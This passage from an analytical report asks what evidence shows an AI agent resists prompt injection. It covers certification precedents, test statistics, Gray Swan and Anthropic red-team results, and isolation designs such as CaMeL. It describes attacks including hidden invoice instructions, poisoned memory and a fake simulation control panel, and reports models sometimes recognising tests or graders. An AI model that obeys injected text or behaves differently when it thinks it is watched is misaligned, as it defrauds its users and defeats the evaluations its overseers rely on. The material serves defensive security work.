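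US law takes a similar approach to medical devices that can connect to the internet. Since 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required manufacturers applying for approval to provide reasonable assurance that such a device is secure. They must also list its software components and submit a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses after sale. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in its guidance that past data cannot predict attacks the way it can predict other failures, so the agency asks instead how easily someone could exploit a weakness. If a manufacturer cannot tell before release, it can either assume the worst case and add controls, or justify a lower estimate. This is probably the closest of these rules to a presumption of vulnerability.

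UN Regulation 155, which the European Union has applied to all new vehicles since July 2024, puts the burden of proof on carmakers. A manufacturer first needs a certificate for how it manages cybersecurity, which lasts at most three years. It then needs approval for each type of vehicle, based on a risk assessment and evidence that the vehicle's protections work. After sale, it must watch for attacks and report to the authority at least once a year. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU in 2024 because the car, designed years earlier, did not comply.

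Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products, describes attackers the most explicitly. An evaluator finds possible attacks and gives each one points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs. The product passes if every attack that works scores above the level expected of the buyer's likely attackers.

The product would rate poorly against the forged invoice under this system. A competent attacker might need a few days (1 point), some skill (3 points) and easy access to the agent's mailbox (1 point), but no inside knowledge or special equipment. That makes 5 points, and any attack scoring below 10 counts as "basic", the weakest category. A low success rate would not necessarily improve the product's rating, because an attack that works once in 500 emails is still easy if the attacker can send 1,000 for almost nothing.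 The score would rise sharply if the attacker also had to deceive a clerk on the telephone or break into the payment system.

A Common Criteria certificate covers a particular version of a product in a stated environment, and it can be nearly worthless if that environment is unrealistic. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a fairly high rating in 2002, but the evaluation assumed a "non-hostile" community of users and required protection only against casual or accidental attempts to break in. The certificate was accurate, but it didn't cover the deliberate attacks a company faced when it connected Windows to the internet. A vendor could get the same kind of certificate for an invoice agent by assuming that all suppliers are honest.

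### What carries over to agents

Assuming failure and relying on external controls are the practices that apply best to AI agents, and the presence of an attacker strengthens the case for both. IEC assumed failure because nobody could estimate how often software would fail by accident. It is even harder to estimate how often an agent will fail under attack, because that depends on what the attacker does next.

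These industries also require less evidence where a failure would do less harm, as with an aircraft's reading light compared with its flight controls. Agents can be graded by severity too, although the scale has to change. Most office agents cannot kill anyone, so requiring aviation's level of evidence for them would make no sense. An agent that drafts replies for a person to read might need only a short record of its settings, while one that can release large payments would need a full assurance case. Grading this way also answers the common complaint that the presumption would treat every agent like an aircraft.

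Re-approval after change is necessary for agents but could be very expensive. If a company's safety argument depends on how well a model resists injections, the company has to review that argument for each new model. It may also have to do so after a change it never sees, such as the diversion of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model. If the company relies instead on a payment system that rejects unconfirmed accounts, it can change the model without revising its argument. It would need a new review only when it gave the agent another tool or more authority. Regulators in other fields have found ways to reduce this work. For example, the FDA can approve a plan for certain future changes to a medical device, so that the manufacturer does not have to apply again for each one.

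Evidence about the development process only partly carries over to AI agents. Under DO-178C, a developer traces each requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it, and tests based on the requirements also reveal code that serves none of them. A language model's behaviour comes from training, and no line of code corresponds to the requirement "ignore instructions in invoices". An assessor could examine how a developer trained and tested the model, but this would justify much less confidence than the same work on conventional software. The aviation methods would work on the harness and the payment system, which are conventional software.

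Numerical limits such as one in a billion do not apply well to AI agents, and neither does most of the credit that regulators give for long service. A year without a known attack might mean that the agent is secure, that nobody has tried to attack it, or that nobody has noticed an attack. Service records would be more useful if companies had to report and investigate attacks on agents, as airlines do with accidents.

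### The Boeing 737 MAX and the choice of judge

A strict burden of proof can fail if the wrong people decide whether the applicant has met it. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high, and a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

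Section 25.1309 was already in force and should have prevented this, since it does not allow a single failure to be catastrophic. But the safety argument depended on how Boeing classified the failure. Boeing had classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, and at that level the rule allows a single failure to be the cause if it is rare enough.

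The classification in turn depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within about four seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested the pilots' response in a simulator without simulating the faulty sensor, which would also have set off several confusing alarms. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this.

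MCAS appears to have worked as Boeing's engineers designed it to. Daniels had observed years earlier that in most computer-related airliner incidents, the software correctly followed requirements that turned out to be unsafe. Holloway and Graydon's analysis points to the same weakness, because checking software against its requirements cannot reveal that the requirements are wrong. An invoice agent would have the equivalent flaw if its payment system worked as specified but accepted a change of bank details from the same mailbox as the invoice.

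The FAA had long delegated much of the work of checking manufacturers' evidence to the manufacturers' own employees, including Boeing's. Rushby, writing before the crashes, acknowledged that this might look like a fox guarding a henhouse. He also gave two reasons for it: insiders know their systems better than outside reviewers, and the FAA could not supply enough people to do the job. The House committee concluded that the FAA had delegated too much and that the arrangement created conflicts of interest. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who did this work reported feeling undue pressure.

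Congress changed the certification law in 2020, and the FAA revised its guidance on section 25.1309 partly in response. An applicant whose safety argument depends on the crew should now verify that a warning will appear, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. If they can't, the applicant has to change the task or the system. The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify human error, so it relies on specialists and, in complex cases, on simulators or test flights.

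A vendor that relies on a clerk to approve payments is making the same kind of assumption as Boeing. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, most testers approved a clearly dangerous command, so the vendor should not expect a buyer to assume that the clerk will pay attention. The vendor could add forged invoices to the approval queue, under realistic time pressure, and report how many the clerks caught.

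Buyers and regulators will also be tempted to let vendors assess their own agents, because the vendor knows its product best, few buyers can test an agent properly, and a public authority would struggle to hire enough experts. Paying an outside laboratory only partly solves the problem, because a vendor can choose one with a reputation for leniency. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew the result of the 2012 simulator test and did not report it, which suggests that whoever judges an agent would also need the right to see the tests that went badly, as well as the ones the vendor chose to submit.

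## Can test results rebut the presumption?

Test results can show that attackers rarely hijack an agent under stated conditions, but no practical amount of testing can show that they almost never will. A good result is stronger evidence if the testers tried many different situations and attacked about as hard as real attackers would.

### What a clean result rules out

Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in the 129 scenarios of Anthropic's July browser test with auto mode on. The Decoder headlined its report *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

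To see what a clean result proves, suppose attacks would succeed in a share p of all the situations the agent might meet, and testers pick n of them at random. The chance that all n tests come out clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large and about 2.3% for 129 scenarios. If the true rate were higher than 2.3%, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call 2.3% the 95% upper bound. The true rate may be far lower, but the test does not establish that.

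| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 72 | 4.1% |
| 129 | 2.3% |
| 720 | 0.42% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

The bound depends on what counts as a trial. Anthropic made ten attempts in each browser scenario, and counting all 1,290 would lower the bound to 0.23%. But ten attempts in one scenario share the same task and tools, so they are much weaker evidence about other situations than ten new scenarios would be. The clean test of Claude Code has the same structure, and its bound is 0.42% counting all 720 attempts but 4.1% counting the 72 scenarios. A cautious buyer would use the bound based on scenarios.

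Even that figure applies to a buyer only if the test scenarios resemble the buyer's own situation. Anthropic chose its 129 environments by hand, and nobody has a list of all possible situations to sample from at random.

Clean results are most informative when the failure being tested for is fairly common. Kaur (2026) works this out for tests of harmful output from AI models in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. With 520 trials, a clean result is about 14 times as likely if the true failure rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it hardly helps to tell those rates apart.

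A single failure does not always count against the system. At a failure rate of 1%, testers would expect about five failures in 520 trials, so seeing just one favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by about seven to one. For a buyer who only needs a rate below 1%, one failure in a test this large is not a reason to reject the agent.

### Why very low rates are out of reach

Engineers faced the same arithmetic problem when they tried to prove that aircraft software was safe. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours before failing, so testers running 10,000 copies at once would expect to wait about 114 years for the first failure.

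Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered how far to trust a program when the only evidence is a period without failures. In their model, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for another t hours without failing. If the same formula is applied to attacks, an agent that has resisted 720 attempts has only an even chance of resisting all of the next 720. Greater confidence has to come from other knowledge, such as how the system is built.

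Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system handled one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall to 16 days. Ashmore (2014) also argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

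The accounts-payable agent is closer to this exception than to a flight-control system. It handles 10,000 invoices a year, or about one an hour, and its vendor can test many copies in parallel. If each trial took a minute, 100 copies could finish three million trials in three weeks. At an assumed ten cents a trial, the test would cost $300,000, which a large vendor could afford.

The harder problem is finding three million attacks worth trying. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a look back at the pair's earlier paper, noted that cheaper computers had made very long tests feasible. Other doubts then mattered more, such as whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the method of judging results. With agents, the main doubt is whether the attacks are varied enough. A program could generate three million versions of the forged invoice, but if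 the model has learned to resist that trick, most of them would add almost no evidence. They also would not cover tricks that thieves have yet to invent.

A vendor might try to avoid such a large test by multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards. Anthropic says that auto mode's two checks, on incoming data and on outgoing actions, "fail independently". If they do, about 300 clean trials of each check would support a bound of one in 10,000 on their combined failure rate, which would otherwise need 30,000 trials.

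Butler and Finelli warned against assuming that failures are unrelated. Unless engineers know this to be true, they have to measure how often the safeguards fail together, which takes as many trials as testing the whole system. Safeguards that act at different points can still fail together. For example, a check on inputs might miss a forged invoice because it contains only an ordinary request for payment, and a check on the agent's actions might then allow the payment because it looks routine.

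### Why attempts are not independent

The success rate for single attempts does not predict how often a persistent attacker will succeed, because successes cluster in certain scenarios. The gap seen with Claude Opus 4.5 also appears with GPT-5.6 Sol. On Gray Swan's July benchmark, its attack success rate was 3.1% per attempt, which would imply 1 − 0.969^15 = 37.6% within 15 attempts if they were independent, but the reported figure was 20.0%.

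A simple pattern could produce the GPT-5.6 Sol figures. If attacks succeeded 14% of the time in 22% of the scenarios and never in the others, the average success rate would be 3.1% for one attempt and about 20% within 15. The real pattern is surely less regular. But in this example, an attacker who knew which scenarios were weak would succeed in about 90% of them within 15 attempts. Clustering the successes in some scenarios lowers the 15-attempt average, but it helps an attacker who can choose a target.

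Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found a way to predict how repeated attempts increase the success rate of jailbreaks. They assumed that each harmful request has its own chance of success, and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Under this assumption, the share of requests that the model still resists after many attempts, N, shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), where α describes how many requests are very hard to break. If α is 0.4, for example, making ten times as many attempts cuts that share by about 60%.

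Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict attack success rates at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack method did worse than another on the first attempt against GPT-4.1-mini but had overtaken it by the fifteenth, so a buyer should ask for results at several numbers of attempts. Their prediction method estimates the effect of repeating a known kind of attack, but it does not detect new kinds.

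Attackers can also reuse attacks that work. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks from the Gray Swan competition on the same models, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. A thief who finds one working email in 10,000 attempts can therefore send it again with roughly even odds of success. During the competition, successes rose roughly in line with attempts and showed no sign of levelling off.

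### How many compromises a year?

A company deciding whether to deploy an agent needs to know how many compromises to expect each year. This is the number of attacks per year multiplied by the average chance that an attack succeeds. The table applies this calculation to the accounts-payable agent, assuming that every attack is a separate email and that nothing outside the model blocks the payment. Nobody knows how many attacks a typical company would receive, so the table uses three possible numbers.

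| Success rate per attack | 10 attacks a year | 100 attacks | 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1%, as for GPT-5.6 Sol in July | 0.31 | 3.1 | 31 |
| 2.3%, the upper bound from 129 clean scenarios | 0.23 | 2.3 | 23 |
| 0.2%, as for Opus 5 in July | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2 |
| One in a million | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

These rates come from tests of other tasks, so the table shows the scale of the problem rather than a forecast. With 100 attacks a year, a rate of 0.2% means an average of one compromise every five years, which many companies could accept if the loss were modest. But a vendor with 5,000 such customers would see about 1,000 compromises a year across all of them, so a regulator might want a stricter limit than any single buyer.

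The averages also apply only if thieves do not concentrate on weak points. In the July computer-use test of Opus 5, every successful attack came from one scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5%, compared with 0.54% overall. If thieves sent 100 emails a year that exploited such a weakness, the company should expect seven or eight compromises a year, rather than the one every two years predicted from the average rate.

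### What makes a test credible

Nasr and colleagues argue that testers should adapt their attacks to the defence and should not artificially restrict their computing budget. By their standard, a defence is not secure if someone can break it with a cluster of computers in a day. That standard suits research into whether a defence works at all. A company buying an invoice agent is concerned more narrowly with whether an attack would cost a thief more than it earned. A test report for buyers should therefore state how much time, money and inside knowledge the attackers had, and how their success grew with the number of attempts.

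The attackers also need to succeed more often against weak agents than against strong ones. Kaur gives a hypothetical example of a campaign that beats 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the system is safe improve by a factor of nine. If the campaign instead beats 85% of safe systems, five failures provide less evidence of safety than the single failure did in the first case. Testers can check how well their attacks distinguish between agents by running them on one with known weaknesses. If they cannot hijack that agent either, a clean result on the agent being tested mainly shows that the attackers were unskilled.

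Testers should also try attacks that develop over several messages. Contestants in the Gray Swan competition could see the agent's whole conversation but had only one message to change its behaviour. A real thief usually knows less, but can pose as an honest supplier and write to an accounts-payable agent for weeks before sending a forged invoice.

Published attack success rates also depend on what counts as a success, which is one reason to compare them carefully. In the competition, attacks made Gemini 2.5 Pro carry out the harmful action about 16% of the time. The published rate was 8.5% because it included only attacks that also met the conditions for the agent's reply, such as hiding the action. A company that pays a thief loses the money whether or not the agent mentions it, so 16% is the more relevant figure for an invoice agent. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova,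 Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many conclusions about which system is safer are based on rates that are not comparable.

Testers should attack the product the company will use, including its tools, instructions, approval steps and any substitute model. They should also include legitimate invoices, because an agent that rejected everything would pass a test made only of attacks. Reports need to give results by scenario. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on computer use in 2025, safeguards cut the success rate of a single attempt from 14.2% to 9.1%. But with 200 attempts at each scenario, the attacker's success rate was 85.7% without safeguards and 92.9% with them, so the safeguards did not reduce the success rate of persistent attacks.

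#### Unpublished failures

Buyers need to know the results of every test a vendor ran, because a vendor that publishes only its best result can make a vulnerable agent look secure. If attacks would succeed in 2% of situations, a test of 129 scenarios would still record no successful attacks about 7% of the time. A vendor that ran ten such tests, each with new scenarios, would have a better than even chance of getting at least one with no successful attacks.

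A similar problem arises if the vendor fixes each failure and repeats the same test until no attack works. The clean result then shows only that the agent resists attacks its developers have already seen. Independent testers could keep some scenarios secret and use each one only once. They should also set the number of trials in advance and publish every outcome, in enough detail for a buyer to judge it but without giving attackers a working method.

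#### When results expire

A change to the agent can invalidate earlier test results. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that an attempted repair may introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it could make the program. They thought engineers could regain confidence only by running the repaired program for a long time without failures. The same reasoning applies to giving the accounts-payable agent a new model, another tool or broader permissions.

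Results also go out of date as attackers improve, so Dziemian and colleagues plan to update their benchmark every quarter. Even a perfect score may not carry over to the next version of a model. In the 2025 computer-use test, Gray Swan's automated attacker never succeeded against Opus 4.5 with thinking on. In July 2026, it succeeded in seven of 14 scenarios against the later Opus 4.8. The attacker may have improved or the newer model may have been weaker, but either way a buyer would have needed a new test.

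Retesting every three months, and after any significant change, would be a reasonable starting point. A smaller set of tests might be enough for a minor change, such as new wording in the agent's instructions.

### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently if it suspects that it is being tested. Opus 4.5 mentioned this possibility in fewer than 10% of Anthropic's automated behaviour checks, mostly when the setting was unusual or unrealistic. Opus 5 voiced such suspicions less often than several other recent Claude models, and Anthropic could not identify why. However, its internal activity showed that it was sometimes aware of a grader without saying so. These findings concern the models' general behaviour, and Anthropic did not measure how awareness of being tested affects prompt injection.

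If a model recognised half of the trials as tests and resisted every attack in those, the measured attack success rate would be half the true one. A clean result in 129 scenarios would then be equivalent to a clean result in only about 65, raising the upper bound on the success rate from 2.3% to 4.5%. If the model recognised every trial, the test would not measure its ordinary behaviour at all. Kaur notes that more trials would not solve this problem, since they would all measure how the model behaves when it thinks someone is testing it.

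A model that suspects it is being tested might also be easier to hijack. The most widely successful attack in the Gray Swan competition told models that they were in a simulation and gave them a fake control panel. With small changes, it worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues think the models wrongly treated the panel's instructions as privileged commands. The attack may also have worked because models take fewer precautions when they believe their actions have no real effects.

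Testers can make the agent less likely to recognize a test by hiding a few attacks among thousands of ordinary messages in a copy of the company's mailbox. They can also vary how artificial the setting looks. If the agent resists attacks much better in an obviously artificial setting than in a realistic one, the buyer should rely on the realistic result.

### Bug bounties and records from use

A bug bounty pays outsiders to find weaknesses in a product. Participants can attack the current version with any method they like, so a bounty can uncover attacks that a fixed benchmark lacks. It also gives a rough estimate of what an attack costs. The Gray Swan competition had a $40,000 prize pool and produced 8,648 successful attacks, which is less than $5 in prize money per successful attack. Opus 4.5 was the hardest target, but contestants still succeeded about 60 times in 12,000 attempts, in 13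 of 37 scenarios.

A vendor could offer $20,000 to anyone who makes its invoice agent send a test payment to an unapproved account. If skilled people tried for months and failed, that would be good evidence that the attack costs more than most thieves would want to spend. The vendor should publish the number of participants and attempts, because an unclaimed reward is weak evidence if few people tried to win it. A thief who finds an attack might also leave the reward unclaimed because keeping the attack secret could earn more.

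Records from ordinary use involve real attackers, but companies rarely know how many attacks their agents have faced. Even if a company knew that its agent had resisted all 100 attacks in a year, the upper bound on the success rate would be 3.0%, which is higher than the bound from Anthropic's browser test. A vendor that pooled such records from 1,000 customers would have 100,000 attacks and a bound of 0.003%. That bound would be meaningful only if customers noticed and reported successful attacks. It would also cover only past attacks, which might be much cruder than future ones.

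Field records are more useful for withdrawing trust than for granting it. One confirmed compromise shows that an attack works on the deployed product, so the company should suspend the agent's authority to make payments until it understands what happened and has tested a fix.

### What a pass could justify

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends explicit claims of dependability, because no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions. A test could support such a claim for the accounts-payable agent. For example, independent attackers with a budget of £50,000 might try 300 varied scenarios without making the agent pay a thief. The upper bound on the attack success rate would then be 1% for that version of the agent, with those tools, against attackers of similar ability. The claim would expire after three months or when the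 vendor changed the model.

The company could use this result to decide how much authority to give the agent. If it expects 100 attacks a year, a success rate of 1% means one compromise a year. If it is willing to lose £20,000 a year on average, it should limit the loss from each compromise to £20,000. Raising that limit to £200,000 would require about 3,000 clean scenarios. The payment system has to enforce the limit, because a hijacked model would not stay within it. The limit must also cover every payment the agent could make before someone noticed.

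The estimate of 100 attacks is the least reliable number in this calculation, and the company should reduce the limit if more than 100 arrive. The company has to choose the £20,000 figure itself, because no test can determine it. Similarly, Littlewood and Strigini regarded setting looser safety requirements early in a system's life as a social and political decision about acceptable risk.

Some agents can cause losses that no payment limit would contain. An agent that can read a company's whole customer database and email outsiders could leak everything in a single message. For a loss that large, the company might need the attack success rate to be closer to one in a million than one in 100, and test results alone should not lift the presumption.

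## Can the design of the system rebut the presumption?

A well-designed system can rebut the presumption for particular actions, because some restrictions hold even if an attacker controls everything the model writes. The company still needs evidence that the restriction works and covers the feared harm, but that evidence is about ordinary software rather than the model.

### Taking away what the attack needs

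The simplest redesign removes one of the three properties of a covered agent. The company could remove untrusted input by having its own staff type each invoice into a form. It could remove the tools by letting the agent only write text for a clerk to copy. It could remove the credentials by withholding the login that creates payments. Each change is effective but also gives work back to the staff.

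The privilege-drop rule that David C quotes applies the same idea from moment to moment. When an agent reads a supplier's email, it drops to that supplier's privileges. If it has read emails from two suppliers, it should keep only the privileges they share, because otherwise one supplier could use the other's privileges.

The harness can safely restore the privileges only when it starts again without the supplier's text, and even then saved notes can carry an attack forward. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives an example. On Monday, a user asks an agent to fetch an invoice and remember its details, which include an attacker's bank account. On Tuesday, the user asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday", and the agent uses the stored account. The restriction therefore has to stay attached to the data when the agent stores it.

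*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) states a similar principle. Once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. Taken literally, this would stop an agent that reads invoices from ever paying one. Designers can avoid this by splitting the agent so that only a part that never reads untrusted input can act.

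### How CaMeL separates reading from acting

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent between two language models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works.

A privileged model receives the user's request, which CaMeL assumes to be honest, and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of the Python language. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the program needs information from an untrusted document, the interpreter passes the document to a quarantined model, which has no tools and returns only the information requested. The privileged model never sees the document or the answer. For an invoice, a careless plan might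 look like this:

```
invoice = read_attachment(email)
details = quarantined_model("Find the order number and bank account", invoice)
order   = find_order(details.order_number)
schedule_payment(account=details.bank_account, amount=order.amount)
```

Suppose the invoice contains invisible instructions to pay all open invoices to an attacker's account. The quarantined model may follow them, but it can return only an order number and an account number. It cannot add more payments, because the program makes a single call to the payment tool and nothing in the invoice can change the program. This protection, called control-flow integrity, is not enough here because the quarantined model can still return the attacker's account number, and the program will then send the payment there.

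CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it. The account number keeps its label through every step. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call. Nikolaou and colleagues give a suitable rule for payments: neither the recipient nor the amount may derive from untrusted data. Under that rule, the interpreter would refuse to run the last line of the program.

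The labels have to apply to each argument of a tool call separately. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) considers a case where the user chooses a message's recipient but the text comes from an outside document. In an attack, the document also supplies the recipient. A policy that labels only the call as a whole must either block the legitimate message or allow the attack.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, messaging, travel and banking software. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) reports that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The protection therefore reduced the number of tasks solved by about one-twelfth. "Provable" here means that text in a document cannot make the interpreter break its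 policies, though the policies may still allow some harmful actions.

CaMeL also requires someone to document the format of each tool's results in advance, because the privileged model writes code to handle data it has not seen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several cooperating agents, describes this as a modest, one-time job.

A plan gives this protection only if software enforces it. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) reports tests of four models against carefully written injections. On average, attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time against agents that chose each step as they went, and 79.05% against agents that first wrote a plan as guidance. Each model faced 500 attacks in each mode. A buyer told that an agent "plans first" should ask whether software stops it from departing from the plan.

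### Simpler designs with the same aim

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues set out six design patterns and apply them to ten kinds of application. CaMeL is the most elaborate of the designs they describe.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile content can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it arrives in the results |
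| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything untrusted | Change what goes into a call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a tightly restricted answer, such as yes or no | Change the answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | A privileged model handles untrusted values by name without seeing them | Change the value behind the name |
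| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change values, unless a policy stops it |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt once it has turned the prompt into a query | Influence the query |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate map-reduce with an agent that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. One model examines each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can use a malicious file to make the model count it as an invoice, but could have achieved the same thing by sending a fake invoice. The malicious file cannot make the agent send other files to an outsider.

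All six patterns stop the agent from doing arbitrary tasks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, and they recommend building agents for specific applications. A vendor could therefore make a much better case for an invoice agent than for an assistant that does whatever its user asks.

### How much stricter tracking costs

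CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s that limits where data may go and what it may influence. Girrens and Wang apply it more strictly in SPA. Each value has a confidentiality level C (how secret it is) and an integrity level I (how trusted it is). Information may flow from a source s to a destination d only if C(s) ≤ C(d) and I(d) ≤ I(s). This prevents secrets from reaching a less protected destination and untrusted data from being used in an action that requires trusted data.

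A value made from several others takes the highest confidentiality and lowest integrity among them, so a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted. The same applies to decisions. If a plan makes a payment only when the invoice includes a delivery date, the payment depends on the invoice even if the account and amount came from elsewhere. SPA checks the whole plan before running any tool and rejects it if any step breaks the rule.

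Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo with GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model. With a fixed plan but no information-flow control, the agent completed 53.0% of tasks and 0.4% of attacks succeeded. With information-flow control turned on, none of 949 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29.0% of tasks. The checks rejected about half of all runs, usually because the plan passed untrusted data to an action that required trusted data.

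Information-flow control stopped four attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. This trade-off looks poor partly because the attacks mainly planted instructions in tool results, and a fixed plan already blocks most of those. The results give little information about attacks that supply only a false value, such as a thief's account number on an otherwise normal invoice. Labels are needed to stop those attacks.

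The difference from CaMeL's 77% probably comes partly from the model and partly from the rules. CaMeL lets developers write a separate policy for each tool and allow sensible exceptions, but every policy has to be right. SPA applies one rule everywhere, which is easier to audit but blocks more legitimate work. Girrens and Wang suggest recovering some of that work through "endorsement", which raises a value's trust level after an explicit check.

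Checking a plan in advance can also give a buyer evidence that tests cannot, because a test covers only the situations the tester thought of. CaMeLoT, built by Nikolaou and colleagues, turns a CaMeL plan into a diagram of possible steps and searches every path for a violation. If it finds one, it reports the path to the planner, which can try again. The diagram is a simplification, so CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe plan.

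Isolation works less well for agents that operate a screen. "Send email" has a clear meaning, but a click at a given position might log in, delete a file or open a malicious site, so policies for clicks are hard to write. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a planner write a program covering everything the screen might show. The programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four in AgentDojo. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent completed 28% of 109 tasks on the first attempt and 57% within five attempts.

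An attacker could no longer insert new actions but could still influence which branch the program took. Foerster and colleagues hid a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, and the agent clicked it, which took it to the attacker's site. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code, or asking a second model, did not reliably prevent such attacks. A vendor whose invoice agent works through the accounting system's pages would therefore find it harder to rebut the presumption by design than one whose agent calls functions.

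### The accounts-payable agent, redesigned

A company pays most invoices in the same way, so an engineer can write the program once and no model has to plan anything. The redesigned agent would work as follows:

1. A model with no tools or credentials reads each invoice in a separate session. It returns the supplier number, order number, invoice number and amount in fixed formats, and a yes or no for whether the invoice gives new bank details.
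2. Ordinary software finds the order and checks that it belongs to that supplier, that staff have recorded the delivery, that the amount matches, and that nobody has already paid the invoice.
3. If everything matches, the software pays the amount on the order to the account in the company's supplier record. Its login cannot edit suppliers or orders.
4. Anything else goes to a clerk. If the bank details have changed, the clerk telephones the supplier on the number already on file.
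5. Replies to suppliers use fixed templates and go only to addresses on file.

Under SPA's strict rule, even this agent could not pay, because an untrusted invoice determines which order the software looks up. The match in step 2 therefore has to serve as an endorsement, which is reasonable because the company's own staff placed the order and recorded the delivery. The supplier's email only affects which approved order the company pays for.

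| Attack | Can it still work? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible text orders payment of all open invoices to a new account | No | Money goes only to accounts in the supplier record, one matched order at a time |
| An email asks for the supplier list | No | The model has no tools, and replies use templates |
| An invoice plants instructions for a later session | No | The system keeps only the fixed fields |
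| Hidden text makes the model report a different order | Yes, with limited effect | The software may pay an approved order early, but the money goes to that order's supplier |
| A supplier bills for goods that staff wrongly recorded as delivered | Yes | The invoice satisfies the policy |
| A thief persuades a clerk to change a supplier's bank details | Yes | The software trusts the supplier record |
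| Someone floods the company with invoices that do not match | Yes | They fill the clerks' queue and may make the clerks careless |

A false invoice that satisfies the policy is probably the most important remaining attack. Aljumaily and colleagues found the same kind of residual risk in their simulations, such as a permitted report with false contents or a permitted email containing a phishing link. Checking the arguments of tool calls more thoroughly does not help, because the policy allows everything in the call. However, suppliers overcharged companies long before AI agents existed, and auditors already look for overcharging.

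The redesign also adds work for a clerk, who has to handle invoices with part-deliveries, added freight charges or missing order numbers. The company could run last year's invoices through the checks to count how many would fail. If 2,000 of its 10,000 invoices failed to match, the agent would still handle the other 8,000 without any model deciding where money goes.

### When the content has to decide what happens

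The main objection to isolation is that legitimate tasks often depend on the contents of a document. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice without giving her account number. The agent has to look it up, so a tool's output must influence the payment, although the tool has no authority to choose the recipient.

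Ahad and colleagues studied defences that treat the influence of outside content as a sign of attack. In 24 matched cases, they moved a required value, such as the account number, from the user's request to a legitimate tool's result. The action stayed the same, but its score became more attack-like in every case, and the average change was larger than when they replaced the authorised action with an unauthorised one. In a separate test, a monitor that examined influential text cut attack success from 16% to 0%, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed from 60% to 28%.

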